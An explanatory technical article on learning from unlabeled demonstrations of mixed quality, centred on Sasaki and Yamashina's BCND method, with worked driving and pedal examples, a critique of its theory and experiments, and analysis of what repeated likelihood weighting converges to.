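# Weighting noisy demonstrations by the learner's own likelihood

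## Learning from demonstrations of unknown quality

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of people or other programs doing it. This is easier for engineers than writing the behavior down as rules or designing a reward function, a numerical score that the system would try to raise by trial and error. Robot arms, self-driving cars and game-playing programs all learn by imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that language models also fit the description, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the thing to copy.

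Demonstrations usually come from several people, who differ in skill. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, give the example of electric-vehicle driving data, where the drivers' skill varies widely and is not labeled. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, asked five older adults at a retirement facility to show a robot arm how to open a microwave. Lay users' demonstrations tend to contain oscillations, abrupt corrections and long detours, even when they complete the task. One group of methods tries to learn the skilled behavior from such data without labels for the good parts, using the learner's own probabilities to weight each example.

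### Behavioral cloning and what it copies

Suppose ten drivers approach the same junction at 50 km/h. Three begin to brake forty metres before the stop line. The other seven wait another twenty metres and then brake hard. The *state*, s, is the driver's situation at the moment of choice, including speed, distance and the color of the light. The *action*, a, is what the driver does. A demonstration is a record of such state-action pairs, and the ordered pairs from a whole drive form a trajectory. A *policy*, π(a|s), is the learner's rule, which gives each action a probability in each state (or a density, where actions vary continuously). The *likelihood* of a recorded action is the probability or density that the policy gives it. If a policy puts 0.9 on braking at forty metres, the action recorded at that point has likelihood 0.9 for each of the three early brakers and 0.1 for each of the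 seven late ones.

Behavioral cloning (BC) is the simplest way to get a policy from such data. It treats the recorded actions as the right answers in an ordinary supervised-learning problem and adjusts the policy to make them as likely as possible:

maximize over π: Σ log π(a|s), summed over all recorded pairs (s, a).

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) describes behavioral cloning as widely used in robotics, where developers now apply it to very large collections of human demonstrations.

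The score is highest when the policy π(a|s) equals the data action distribution p(a|s), the frequency of each action in state s across all the demonstrations, good and bad. The average score in a state is Σ p(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions. This equals a constant that depends only on the data, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to π, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. At the junction, the cloned policy therefore brakes early with probability 0.3 and late with probability 0.7, for an average log-likelihood of about −0.61. A policy that brakes early with probability 0.9 drives better but scores about −1.64.

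This result assumes plenty of data and a policy flexible enough to represent p. A less flexible policy can favor an action that no demonstrator took. Suppose the action is pedal pressure, with the skilled drivers at 50 percent and the rest at 10, and the policy is a single bell curve of fixed width. Its best fit centers on the average, 22 percent.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used the same observation to show a limit on pure copying. In their model, every example comes from a demonstrator picked at random, so the policy that fits best is the plain average of the demonstrators. Because expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, this average cannot beat the best demonstrator.

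Policies cloned from weaker demonstrators can fall well short of those cloned from the best. Robomimic, a public set of simulated manipulation tasks, sorts its human teleoperators into Better, Okay and Worse. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) cloned policies from the Better and Worse groups on a task that involves placing a square nut on a rod. The Worse operators' recordings last 1.93 times as long on average. Policies cloned from 100 of them solved 35 percent of episodes within 25 seconds and 52 percent within 100 seconds, against 55 and 57 percent for policies cloned from the Better group. Most of the gap at 25 seconds was therefore due to slowness, which behavioral cloning had copied from the operators. Policies cloned from an equal mix of the two groups solved 47 percent within 100 seconds, fewer than those cloned from the Worse operators alone.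 Differences in style may matter here as much as differences in skill, since mixing data from the two Better operators, at 40 demonstrations, also lowered success compared with using either one's data alone.

A second weakness of BC is compounding error. A small mistake takes the policy into states that the demonstrations hardly cover, where it makes further mistakes. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues have since shown that BC with the logarithmic loss avoids this quadratic growth under certain conditions, while *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the growth can be exponential when actions are continuous.

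### One pooled dataset and no labels

The usual model of mixed data is a weighted sum. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, write the distribution of state-action pairs as

p(s, a) = α p_E(s, a) + (1 − α) p_N(s, a),

where p_E is the distribution that the skilled policy produces, p_N lumps together the unskilled ones, however many there are, and α is the expert share, the fraction of the whole dataset that comes from the skilled policy.

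The fraction is of pairs, not of people or recordings, and the distinction matters. In the half-and-half robot dataset of Guo and colleagues, the Worse operators supplied 50 percent of the recordings but, because they were slow, 66 percent of the short sequences on which the policies trained. The expert share of those sequences was therefore about a third.

The share of skilled data also varies by state. In state s it equals α p_E(s) / (α p_E(s) + (1 − α) p_N(s)), where p_E(s) and p_N(s) are the rates at which the skilled and unskilled policies visit s. At the junction, the share is zero for a car still travelling at 50 km/h twenty metres from the stop line, because all three skilled drivers have already slowed down by then. Reweighting the data cannot recover a skilled action in a state that no skilled demonstrator visited.

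Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, instead assume a single, basically competent demonstrator who departs from the skilled policy at each step with a small probability ε, the non-optimal probability. With ε = 0.05 and fifty steps, the chance of a flawless run is 0.95 to the power 50, or about 8 percent, so discarding every recording that contains a mistake would discard nearly all of them. In the states where a mistake first happens, the BC objective splits into a part with weight 1 − ε that pulls the policy toward the skilled action and a part with weight ε that pulls it toward the mistakes. Sasaki and Yamashina regard the second part as noise that makes the first harder to learn. Their setting is considerably easier to learn from than the general mixture, because a small ε puts skilled actions in the majority at those states by assumption, whereas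 α can take any value.

In the *label-free setting*, the learner receives one pooled dataset with no information about quality, such as scores, rankings, rewards or a subset trusted to be expert. The learner does not know α either. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) compares this setting to offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner uses only logged experience, except that here the reward signal is missing. Some methods for this setting let the learner practise in the environment or a simulator, but without external reward.

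Most other methods for learning from flawed demonstrations need more than the demonstrations themselves. Wu and colleagues need a judge to estimate, for part of the data, the probability that each pair is skilled. They argue that these confidence scores cost less than perfect demonstrations, since a basketball fan can recognize good play without being able to produce it, but they still assume that scoring all the data would be too expensive. The method T-REX, from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), needs demonstrations ranked by quality and infers a reward function from the ranking. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs the reward itself and many trials, which on real hardware take time and can damage the robot. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores each demonstration by its effect on the loss over a small validation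 set, which somebody has to choose as representative of the desired behavior. The least demanding methods rely on a record of who produced each example. *REALM* (2026) estimates expertise from annotators' identities alone, while Pan and colleagues also need at least one query to an expert. Sorting the data by hand is possible in principle, but Sojib and colleagues note that it becomes impractical as datasets grow.

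### Adversarial imitation

BC fits one decision at a time. The main alternative matches the whole pattern of behavior, including which states the policy reaches. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes that pattern by the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), which is roughly how often a policy running in the environment is in state s and takes action a, with later steps counting for less. Policies and achievable occupancy measures correspond one to one. The paper's method, GAIL, trains the policy against a *discriminator*, D(s, a), a classifier that takes a state-action pair and gives the probability that it came from the learner rather than the demonstrations. Training repeats three steps.

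1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise the average of log D over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the demonstrated pairs.
3. Use −log D as a reward and improve the policy a little by reinforcement learning.

The reward is high wherever the discriminator classifies the learner's behavior as demonstration. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is ρ_learner / (ρ_learner + ρ_demo). When the two occupancy measures coincide, its output is one half everywhere, and no change to the policy would raise the reward. Ho and Ermon show that the procedure minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two measures, another mismatch score that is zero only for identical distributions. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while BC never exceeded 60 percent of the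 expert's performance. However, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the experts by reinforcement learning.

Those demonstrations came from trained experts. With pooled data, the target becomes the mixture α ρ_E + (1 − α) ρ_N. A single policy can match this whole mixture, so the learner does not have to settle on one part of it. This is possible because the achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, and any weighted average of two of them is therefore achievable too. Dividing the mixture's value at (s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the matching policy. This policy is p(a|s), the BC optimum, provided that later steps are weighted the same way in the data as in the occupancy measure. GAIL can be much better than BC at staying on the demonstrated path, but with unlimited data both methods aim at the same mixture. Wu and colleagues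 list it as a weakness of GAIL that non-optimal demonstrations produce a non-optimal policy.

### Grading the data with a policy learned from them

Without outside information, demonstrations can only be graded by a model trained on them. *Self-weighting* multiplies each demonstration's loss by the likelihood that the learner's policy assigns to the demonstrated action, so more probable actions count for more in the next round of training. The weight may come from a fixed earlier copy of the policy (a frozen weight), as in Sasaki and Yamashina's method, or from the current policy during training (a live weight). A related approach, RIL-Co, from *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020), keeps the adversarial set-up but changes the discriminator's loss and uses jointly trained models to select data for each other.

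The weighting is circular because the policy that sets the weights is learned entirely from the data being weighted. At the BC optimum, an action's weight is just its frequency, so at the junction late braking gets weight 0.7 and early braking 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the action's frequency gives 0.49 and 0.09. The method therefore amplifies the bad habit of late braking, raising its share of the data from 70 percent to 84 percent after weighting.

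In a different group of ten drivers, four brake at forty metres and the other six split evenly among three mistakes: braking too late, braking far too hard, and not braking at all. Early braking is still a minority behavior, but it is the *mode*, the most probable action in that state. The same weighting therefore raises its share from 40 to 57 percent, which favors the skilled drivers.

Chess is a real example of the second kind. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human games, excluding players above a chosen rating. When the limit was 1000 or 1300, the models reached a rating of about 1500 if they almost always played their most probable move. They exceeded the limit only when the sampling favored probable moves. When the limit was 1500, they did not exceed it.

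We cannot tell from the pooled data which case applies. Suppose a traffic engineer decides that, of the original ten drivers, the seven were right and the three were overcautious. The dataset doesn't change, so every label-free method returns the same policy as before, but that policy is now good instead of bad. The link between frequency and skill has to come from outside the data, usually as an assumption. Sojib and colleagues observe that the method of Sasaki and Yamashina, like several later ways of selecting demonstrations, assumes that most of the data are good, and they doubt that recordings by non-expert users always meet that condition. Self-weighting did not need a majority at the second junction, where four drivers in ten were enough because the other six disagreed with one another. How far this generalizes depends on whether unskilled people make different mistakes or the same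 one.

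## Behavioral cloning weighted by an earlier copy of the policy

Sasaki and Yamashina of Ricoh assume that the demonstrator is right most of the time, so they treat frequent actions as more likely to be skilled. Their method, Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations (BCND), trains a policy by behavioral cloning, weights the same demonstrations by their likelihoods under that policy, and trains again. It needs no labels, and the policy never has to run in the environment during training.

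### The objective and the algorithm

BCND puts a weight on each term of the BC objective. It maximizes

E[ log π_θ(a|s) · π_old(a|s) ],

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy in training, and π_old is a policy that has already trained on the same demonstrations. The weight is frozen: the algorithm computes one number for each recorded pair and keeps it until the round of training ends. An example to which the old policy gave probability 0.9 pulls on the new policy nine times as hard as one to which it gave 0.1.

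*Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) and *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) both describe a family of methods that differ mainly in the weight they use. A constant weight of 1 gives BC. Xu and colleagues get their weight from a discriminator trained with a small set of trusted expert data. Sasaki and Yamashina point out that their objective also has the form of reinforcement learning in which the reward for an action is π_old(a|s) and later steps are ignored. This reward measures agreement with the old policy and contains no information about whether the task succeeds.

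The full algorithm trains several policies in each round:

1. Give every recorded pair a weight of 1, and split the dataset into K disjoint parts.
2. Start K policies from fresh random parameters, and train each on its own part with the current weights.
3. Average them: π_θ(a|s) = (1/K) Σ π_θk(a|s), summed over the K policies.
4. Freeze a copy of this average, and use it to compute a new weight for every pair in the dataset.
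5. Return to step 2 until M rounds are complete, and keep the last average as the final policy.

Sasaki and Yamashina set K and M to 5, so they train 25 networks. The first round is ordinary BC because all its weights are 1, so only the other four rounds use the old policy. Each round's new weights replace the previous ones instead of multiplying them, and the networks start afresh, so only the weights carry over from one round to the next. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged policy is guaranteed to score at least as high on the weighted objective as its members do on average.

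Suppose that in one state 60 percent of the recorded pedal presses are at the skilled pressure, 50, and the other 40 percent are mistakes at 10. Suppose also, ignoring the ensemble, that the policy is a single bell curve whose center and width are both fitted to the data. Plain BC centers the curve at 34. This is closer to 50 than to 10, so the skilled presses get the higher density, and the mistakes make up only 31 percent of the total weight in the second round. Their share falls to 21 percent in the third round, 10 percent in the fourth and 1 percent in the fifth, where the policy centers on 49.6. If 60 percent of the presses had been mistakes, the fifth-round policy would have centered on 10.4.

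Sasaki and Yamashina illustrate a similar example, also with ε = 0.4, in which the policy settles on the skilled peak over fifteen rounds. They attribute this partly to a "mode seeking" property of the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which BC minimizes. However, the paper they cite for this property, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019), describes that divergence as mode-covering, so the concentration must come from the repeated weighting.

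### Densities as weights

With continuous actions, the weight is a probability density, whose size depends on the width of the distribution and the number of dimensions. In the paper's tests, each action of the simulated four-legged robot consists of eight numbers. A normal distribution over those numbers has a peak density of about 0.0006 if the standard deviation in each dimension is 1, and about 64,000 if it is 0.1. Very small weights would make the gradients very small and training very slow.

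To prevent this, Sasaki and Yamashina multiply the basic learning rate of 0.0001 by

η = K / Σ π_old,k(μ_k(s)|s), summed over the K old policies,

where μ_k(s) is the center of the k-th policy's bell curve. The factor η is therefore one divided by the average peak height. For a single policy, weight times η equals 1 when the demonstrator did exactly what the old policy predicts. It falls to 0.61 for an action one standard deviation away in one dimension, and to 0.01 at three standard deviations. The width of each curve is a learned quantity that does not vary with the state, so η is the same for all examples in a round and leaves their relative weights unchanged.

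The weights also shift emphasis from some states to others. With discrete actions and a policy that matches the data exactly, a state in which 95 percent of the demonstrators chose the same action keeps about 0.91 of its original weight, while a state in which they split 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent keeps 0.28. This makes no difference with unlimited data and a flexible policy, because the policy can fit each state separately. But a real network shares its parameters among all states, so it will fit the states where demonstrators mostly agree more closely than the others. Sagheb and Losey accordingly describe BCND as copying people where they are consistent and ignoring actions with high variability.

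This weighting could be harmful when the difficult part of a task is also essential. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) observes that in robot-arm data the grasp takes up few of the recorded steps, but the task cannot succeed without it. If the first round of BC fits the grasp badly, correct examples of it will get low weights in the second round.

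### Why mistakes hurt a cloned policy

Sasaki and Yamashina support the method by analyzing how mistakes affect BC. The task lasts T steps, and each step has a reward between 0 and 1 that the learner never sees. They make four assumptions.

1. The skilled policy is optimal. No other policy earns more over the whole task, and none earns more when both are judged on the states that some third policy visits. The skilled policy also earns at least as much on its own states as on anyone else's.
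2. When the demonstrator departs from the skilled policy, with the small probability ε at each step, the policy followed instead comes at random from an unknown distribution.
3. Until the first mistake, the expected reward at a step is the ε-weighted mixture of the mistaken and the skilled rewards. After it, the reward is only known to be at least zero.
4. The demonstrator's expected reward never rises from one step to the next.

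Sasaki and Yamashina also take the third assumption to mean that the data contain many episodes that reach the same state, with the skilled action in most of them and a mistake in a fraction ε. Self-weighting depends on this overlap. If every episode passed through different states, the method could compare how often each action occurs only to the extent that the network treats similar states alike.

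From these assumptions they derive a lower bound on the noisy demonstrator's total reward:

J(π_e) ≥ [ (1/T) Σ (1 − ε)^t ] · E[ J_e(π) ], with t running from 0 to T − 1.

Here J(π_e) is the demonstrator's expected total. J_e(π) is the total for a mistaken policy π evaluated on the states the demonstrator visits, and the expectation is over the possible mistaken policies. (1 − ε)^t is the probability that the first t steps contained no mistake, so the bracket is the average probability that a run is still free of mistakes.

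The proof first discards all reward earned after the first mistake, as the third assumption permits. Each term in the remaining sum is the probability of having made no mistake so far times the expected reward, and neither factor increases during the run. By Chebyshev's sum inequality, the average of the products of two such sequences is at least the product of their averages, which separates the bracket from the rewards. Finally, the proof replaces the skilled policy's reward with the lower reward of the mistaken policies.

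With ε = 0.05 the bracket is 0.37 for a task of 50 steps and 0.02 for a task of 1,000. A cloned policy has the same kind of bound, but with ε + ζ in place of ε, where ζ is the additional chance of error from imperfect training. More training can reduce ζ but not the demonstrator's ε. Sasaki and Yamashina conclude that BC cannot do well on noisy data and that the learner has to make fewer mistakes than its teacher.

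The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because a falling lower bound means only a weaker guarantee, and the actual reward may be much higher. The bound falls so fast mainly because the proof assumes no reward after the first mistake, although a driver who brakes late at one junction usually still gets home. The fourth assumption also excludes tasks that give a reward only on completion, such as placing a nut on a rod, where the expected reward is highest at the end. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, note that imitation from fixed recordings can in theory be optimal regardless of the task's length, but that online methods often do better in practice. They argue that on-policy distillation, an online method in which a teacher gives feedback on the learner's own actions, is optimal when expert feedback is noisy.

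Sasaki and Yamashina's other argument starts from the split of the BC objective into a skilled part and a mistaken part. On the states that a run reaches before any mistake, BC minimizes

ε · E[ KL(π ‖ π_θ) ] + (1 − ε) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π_θ) ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, π* the skilled policy and π a mistaken one. They call the term with ε a noisy regularizer, and their argument is that it is hard to approach two targets at once.

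A flexible policy avoids this conflict because it can fit the mixture of both behaviors exactly, and it then repeats the mistakes at the rate ε. The conflict arises when a policy has to fit a single bell curve to both behaviors, because the curve then centers on their average. The paper's networks have this limitation for continuous actions, and collecting more data does not move the center.

Mistakes at these states also take the learner to states that the skilled policy would never visit. Under the assumptions, demonstrations from those states earn little reward, and they make up more of the dataset as ε rises. Raising the probability of the skilled action on the intact part of a run therefore makes the learner act better there and stray less often. BCND is meant to do this by giving the noisy term less weight.

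### Tests with artificial noise

No human being recorded any of the demonstrations in the main experiments. Sasaki and Yamashina trained an expert for each of four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The tasks, Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, all consist of making a simulated legged body move forward. Then they let each expert act while replacing its actions with mistakes at probability ε, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. The mistakes came in three kinds:

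- uniform noise, with each component of the action drawn at random between −1 and 1
- Gaussian noise with variance 1, centered on an action of the expert's own
- the constant action a = 0

The datasets ranged from 5,000 to 100,000 state-action pairs. Sasaki and Yamashina scaled the rewards so that the expert scores 1 and a policy acting at random scores 0, and they ran each experiment five times. They compared BCND with a single cloned policy and with the average of several cloned policies.

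BCND did much better than the single cloned policy on every task. With uniform noise at ε = 0.3, averaging several cloned policies gave a large improvement over using one, but adding more data then hardly helped. BCND kept improving with more data until it reached the expert's level. This would be expected if the mistakes pull the policy's bell curve to the wrong place, since such an error does not average out and the weights remove its cause.

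BCND did not reach the expert's level on every task. In an ablation with 50,000 pairs, it averaged 0.995 on Ant and 1.058 on HalfCheetah, but 0.573 on Hopper and 0.364 on Walker2d.

Two of the three kinds of noise are about as favorable to the method as possible. Uniform mistakes rarely coincide, because their density is only 1/256 everywhere in the eight-dimensional space of Ant actions. The skilled actions therefore form the only peak, even when half of all actions are random. Gaussian mistakes are centered on an action the expert might have taken, so adding more of them lowers the peak without moving it far.

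Only the constant action a = 0 makes the demonstrator repeat the same mistake, and BCND did worse with it than with the other two kinds of noise. Sasaki and Yamashina suggest that the main peak of the mixture may have been near zero. If so, a majority of skilled actions does not guarantee that the main peak lies near the expert's actions, since ε never exceeded 0.5 in these tests. The constant mistakes all land on a single point, so they can form a higher peak than the expert's actions, which spread over a range because the expert's policy is somewhat random.

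Sasaki and Yamashina also ran four tasks with discrete actions: CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and LunarLander. BCND again did much better than BC. The noisy actions were chosen uniformly at random from two to four options, so some were correct by luck, and the skilled action was still the most common one in all of these tests. At ε = 0.5, an expert with one preferred action would take it 75 percent of the time in CartPole, which has two actions, and 62.5 percent of the time in LunarLander, which has four.

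### Comparison with methods that use more information

Another experiment compared BCND with five methods that are allowed to interact with the simulator during training. GAIL and DRIL received only the pooled demonstrations. DRIL (disagreement-regularized imitation learning) trains an ensemble of policies and uses their disagreement to identify states that the demonstrations do not cover. T-REX also received a ranking of the demonstrations by noise level. IC-GAIL and 2IWIL, both developed by Wu and colleagues, received the confidence scores they rely on.

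The data were much noisier than in the other tests. Sasaki and Yamashina generated 10,000 pairs at each of twenty values of ε, from 0.05 to 1.0, and pooled them. These values average 0.525, so slightly more than half of the steps came from the non-optimal policy, far more than the "small probability" in the second assumption.

BCND nevertheless scored 1.06 on Ant, 1.09 on HalfCheetah and 1.00 on Hopper. 2IWIL scored 1.04, 1.02 and 1.22 on the same tasks, and no other method reached the expert's level on all three. GAIL stayed close to the random policy on every task. BCND therefore did about as well on these tasks as 2IWIL, the best of the methods that used both labels and practice, although BCND used neither.

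The result shows that BCND can succeed when skilled steps are in the minority overall, though two features of the data make this less surprising. All the mistakes were uniform noise, so they never concentrated on one wrong action. The noisiest recordings also left the skilled path almost at once, and from then on they mostly contributed mistakes in other states. The demonstrator was therefore mostly right in the states that matter most, those along the skilled path. If each noise level supplies the same number of runs, then among runs that are still flawless after ten steps, the chance that the next step is a mistake averages only about 11 percent.

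The comparison with the confidence-based methods, IC-GAIL and 2IWIL, is also difficult to interpret because their confidence scores may all have been 0. According to the paper's appendix, a demonstration received confidence 1 if its ε was 0 and confidence 0 otherwise, but the pooled data begin at ε = 0.05. If both descriptions are accurate, these methods had no information about which demonstrations were better. T-REX did have a usable ranking, and BCND scored higher than T-REX on all three tasks.

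### Limits of the method

Sasaki and Yamashina note that the method takes K × M times as much computation as BC, or 25 times with their settings. Xu and colleagues ran it with five policies and measured more than seven times the running time of BC. Sasaki and Yamashina also note that compounding error from imperfect training, the ζ in the bound, remains unless the demonstrations are plentiful.

The most serious limit is that the policy fits the mistaken behavior when the main peak of the mixture lies nearer to that behavior than to the skilled one. This can happen when ε is large or when the mistakes are more tightly concentrated than the skilled actions. Suppose skilled drivers press the pedal at about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and one press in ten is a mistake at about 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mixture's density is 0.072 at the skilled peak and 0.080 at the mistaken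 one, so the mode is a mistake even though nine presses in ten are skilled. A policy that starts as one wide bell curve would probably still end up near 50, because its first fit lies close to the skilled presses and is too broad to pick out a narrow spike. This does not protect a policy flexible enough to represent both peaks.

The method also assumes that ε is the same in every state. Sasaki and Yamashina note that ε commonly varies between states in practice, but leave that case to future work. When it varies, a low average ε does not guarantee that the skilled action is the most common one where the task is difficult. In a 100-step task, for example, a demonstrator might err 2 percent of the time on 95 steps and 60 percent of the time on the five hardest, for an average ε of about 0.05. If the demonstrator tends to make the same mistake on the hard steps, weighting by likelihood will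 reduce the errors on the 95 easy steps but reinforce the mistake on the other five.

Later tests by other researchers are consistent with this. Sagheb and Losey found BCND most competitive when the optimal action was also the most common. Chen and colleagues found that it performed about as well as an average of plain cloned policies, and Xu and colleagues usually found it worse than BC when most of the data was poor.

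## What repeated self-weighting converges to

BCND does best when the skilled action is also the most common one, because of how each round of weighting changes the data's action distribution p(a|s). The result of repeated weighting depends on whether the policy is flexible or a single Gaussian.

### Powers of the data distribution

Take one state and a policy that can represent any distribution over actions. If π_k is the frozen policy from the previous round, the next round maximizes

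Σ p(a|s) π_k(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions.

This is the BC score with p(a|s) π_k(a|s) in place of p(a|s). The products do not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their sum, Z_k(s), does not change which policy scores best. Since BC matches whatever distribution it receives, the new policy is

π_{k+1}(a|s) = p(a|s) π_k(a|s) / Z_k(s).

BCND's first round is plain BC, so the policy equals p(a|s). The second round gives p(a|s)², the third p(a|s)³, and round m gives p(a|s)^m, rescaled each time to add up to 1.

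Suppose 60 percent of the recorded actions in a state are skilled and 40 percent are one particular mistake. After BCND's default of five rounds, the shares are proportional to 0.60^5 = 0.078 and 0.40^5 = 0.010, which normalize to 0.88 and 0.12. If instead 45 percent are skilled and 55 percent are the same mediocre action, the shares after five rounds are 0.27 and 0.73. The table shows the skilled share after each round for both cases, and for a third in which the skilled action has 40 percent and three different mistakes have 20 percent each.

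| Round | 60% skilled, one mistake | 45% skilled, one mistake | 40% skilled, three mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain BC) | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 40% | 57% |
| 3 | 77% | 35% | 73% |
| 4 | 84% | 31% | 84% |
| 5 | 88% | 27% | 91% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% |

After m rounds, the ratio between two actions' probabilities is their original ratio raised to the power m. In the limit, the most likely action has all the probability, but convergence is slow when the original probabilities are close. With two actions, the more likely one reaches 99 percent after 12 rounds from a 60–40 split and after 115 rounds from a 51–49 split.

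*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for language models. It analyzes a method that multiplies the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) by the current model's probability for that token, which is a live weight. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already gives some tokens more probability than others, so the formula keeps a factor for the starting model, π_0. After k updates, the policy is proportional to π_0(a|s) p(a|s)^k. If one token is the most common in the data and π_0 gives it any probability, its probability approaches 1 as k grows.

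The starting model can delay this considerably. If it gives the 60 percent token a probability of 0.01 and the 40 percent token 0.99, the 60 percent token overtakes the other only at the twelfth update. The derivation also assumes that each update reaches its optimum. A real gradient step moves the model only slightly, so k does not count training steps. BCND is closer to the assumption because it trains for 500 passes through the data in every round. Its networks also start from random parameters each time, so it has no π_0 to keep.

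With continuous actions, p(a|s) is a density and the limit is its highest peak, which need not contain the most data. In the earlier driving example, mistakes at 10 make up only one press in ten but form a slightly higher peak than the skilled presses at 50. The probability under a peak of p^m depends on its width as well as its height, and the skilled peak is ten times as wide, so a flexible policy would still press at about 50 with probability 0.86 after five rounds. Mistakes would become more likely than skilled presses only at round 22. Stopping early can therefore give a better policy than running the method to its limit.

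### The same result from low-temperature sampling

Changing the temperature, τ, takes less computation to raise probabilities to a power. Software that samples from a trained model usually has this setting, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, as described in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favor the likelier tokens, and as τ approaches zero the model always picks the most probable one.

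Sampling at temperature τ from a cloned policy that has learned p(a|s) gives a distribution proportional to p(a|s)^(1/τ). Round m of self-weighting is therefore the same as plain BC sampled at temperature 1/m, and five rounds correspond to a temperature of 0.2. For discrete actions and a policy that fits the data well, lowering the temperature at run time has the same effect as the four extra rounds of training. A cloned policy sampled at 0.2 would be a natural baseline for BCND on discrete tasks. Any advantage BCND had over it would have to come from the ensemble or from how weighting changes what a limited network learns.

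The equivalence also makes the chess results from *Transcendence* relevant. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators. They prove that the policy beats the best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always taking the most probable action would also beat that demonstrator. Their formal definition applies the temperature to the probabilities instead of their logarithms, which changes the intermediate distributions but not the limit. In their experiments, the gain appeared at a temperature of 0.001, far lower than the temperature equivalent to BCND's five rounds.

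Both procedures sharpen one decision at a time, which is different from favoring the most common whole trajectories. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two differ for text, and a driving example shows why. Suppose 60 percent of drivers go left at a fork and then split evenly among three lanes, while 40 percent go right and all use the same lane. Squaring the probabilities at the fork raises the left road's share to 69 percent. Squaring the probabilities of complete routes lowers it to 43 percent, because each left-hand route has a probability of only 0.2, while the right-hand route has 0.4. If drivers scatter after a choice because it was a bad one, stepwise weighting doesn't use that evidence.

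### When the policy is a single bell curve

BCND's networks for continuous actions cannot represent p^m if p has two peaks, because each network outputs a single bell curve. Suppose first that its width σ is fixed. The best center in each round is then the weighted average of the recorded actions,

μ_new = Σ w_i a_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = exp(−(a_i − μ_old)² / 2σ²).

This is one step of mean shift, a method for finding clusters. *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering* (2015) describes how it starts at a point, moves to an average of the data weighted toward nearby points, and repeats. From nearly any start, it reaches a peak of the smoothed data density. Sasaki and Yamashina call BCND analogous to mean shift. With a fixed width and a single network, the two are identical, and σ sets the amount of smoothing.

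If σ is large, the smoothing can merge two peaks into one that lies between them. Notsu, Komori and Eguchi (2013), in *Spontaneous Clustering via Minimum γ-divergence*, work out when this happens for two normally distributed groups of equal width s. Two separate resting points exist only if half the distance between the groups exceeds √(s² + σ²). This condition is sufficient when the groups are equally large, but groups of unequal size must meet further conditions.

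Take again the 60–40 mixture of skilled presses at 50 and mistakes at 10, but give each group a standard deviation of 5. The policy's standard deviation would have to be below 19.4, but the plain BC fit has 20.2. If it stayed at 20.2, the policy's center would move from 34 to 43.6 and stop there, at a pressure that almost no demonstrator used.

BCND avoids this by refitting the width in every round. If the policy can set its width for this state alone, the rounds go as follows.

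| Round | Mistakes' share of the weight | Center | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain BC) | 40% | 34.0 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 32% | 37.2 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 23% | 40.6 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 14% | 44.2 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 4% | 47.9 | 8.3 |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 49.4 | 4.3 |

The first fit covers both groups. As its center moves toward the larger group, the smaller group loses weight and the curve narrows, so distant presses lose still more weight in the next round. The policy is still between the peaks after three rounds, but it has almost reached the skilled peak by the fifth.

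The narrowing continues because weighting by a bell curve always favors the middle of the data. Even if every press came from one group with standard deviation s, the policy's standard deviation after m rounds would be s/√m. Notsu and colleagues correct for this in their clustering method by multiplying the weighted variance by a constant, which is 2 when the weight is the density itself. This recovers the true spread of a single group. In the example above, BCND reaches the peak because its width shrinks too far. A corrected version starting from the BC fit would instead settle at about 38, with a standard deviation of about 26.

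Its actual networks learn one width for all states, which complicates this. If demonstrators agree closely in most states, the shared width is small even in the few states where they disagree. In those states, the policy moves to the peak nearest its first center, which can belong to a minority. Suppose 45 percent of presses are around 50, 20 percent around 30 and 35 percent around 10, each group with a standard deviation of 5. Plain BC centers the policy at 32. If the shared standard deviation is also 5, the presses around 30 receive 90 percent of the weight in the second round, and the policy settles on the least common of the three behaviors.

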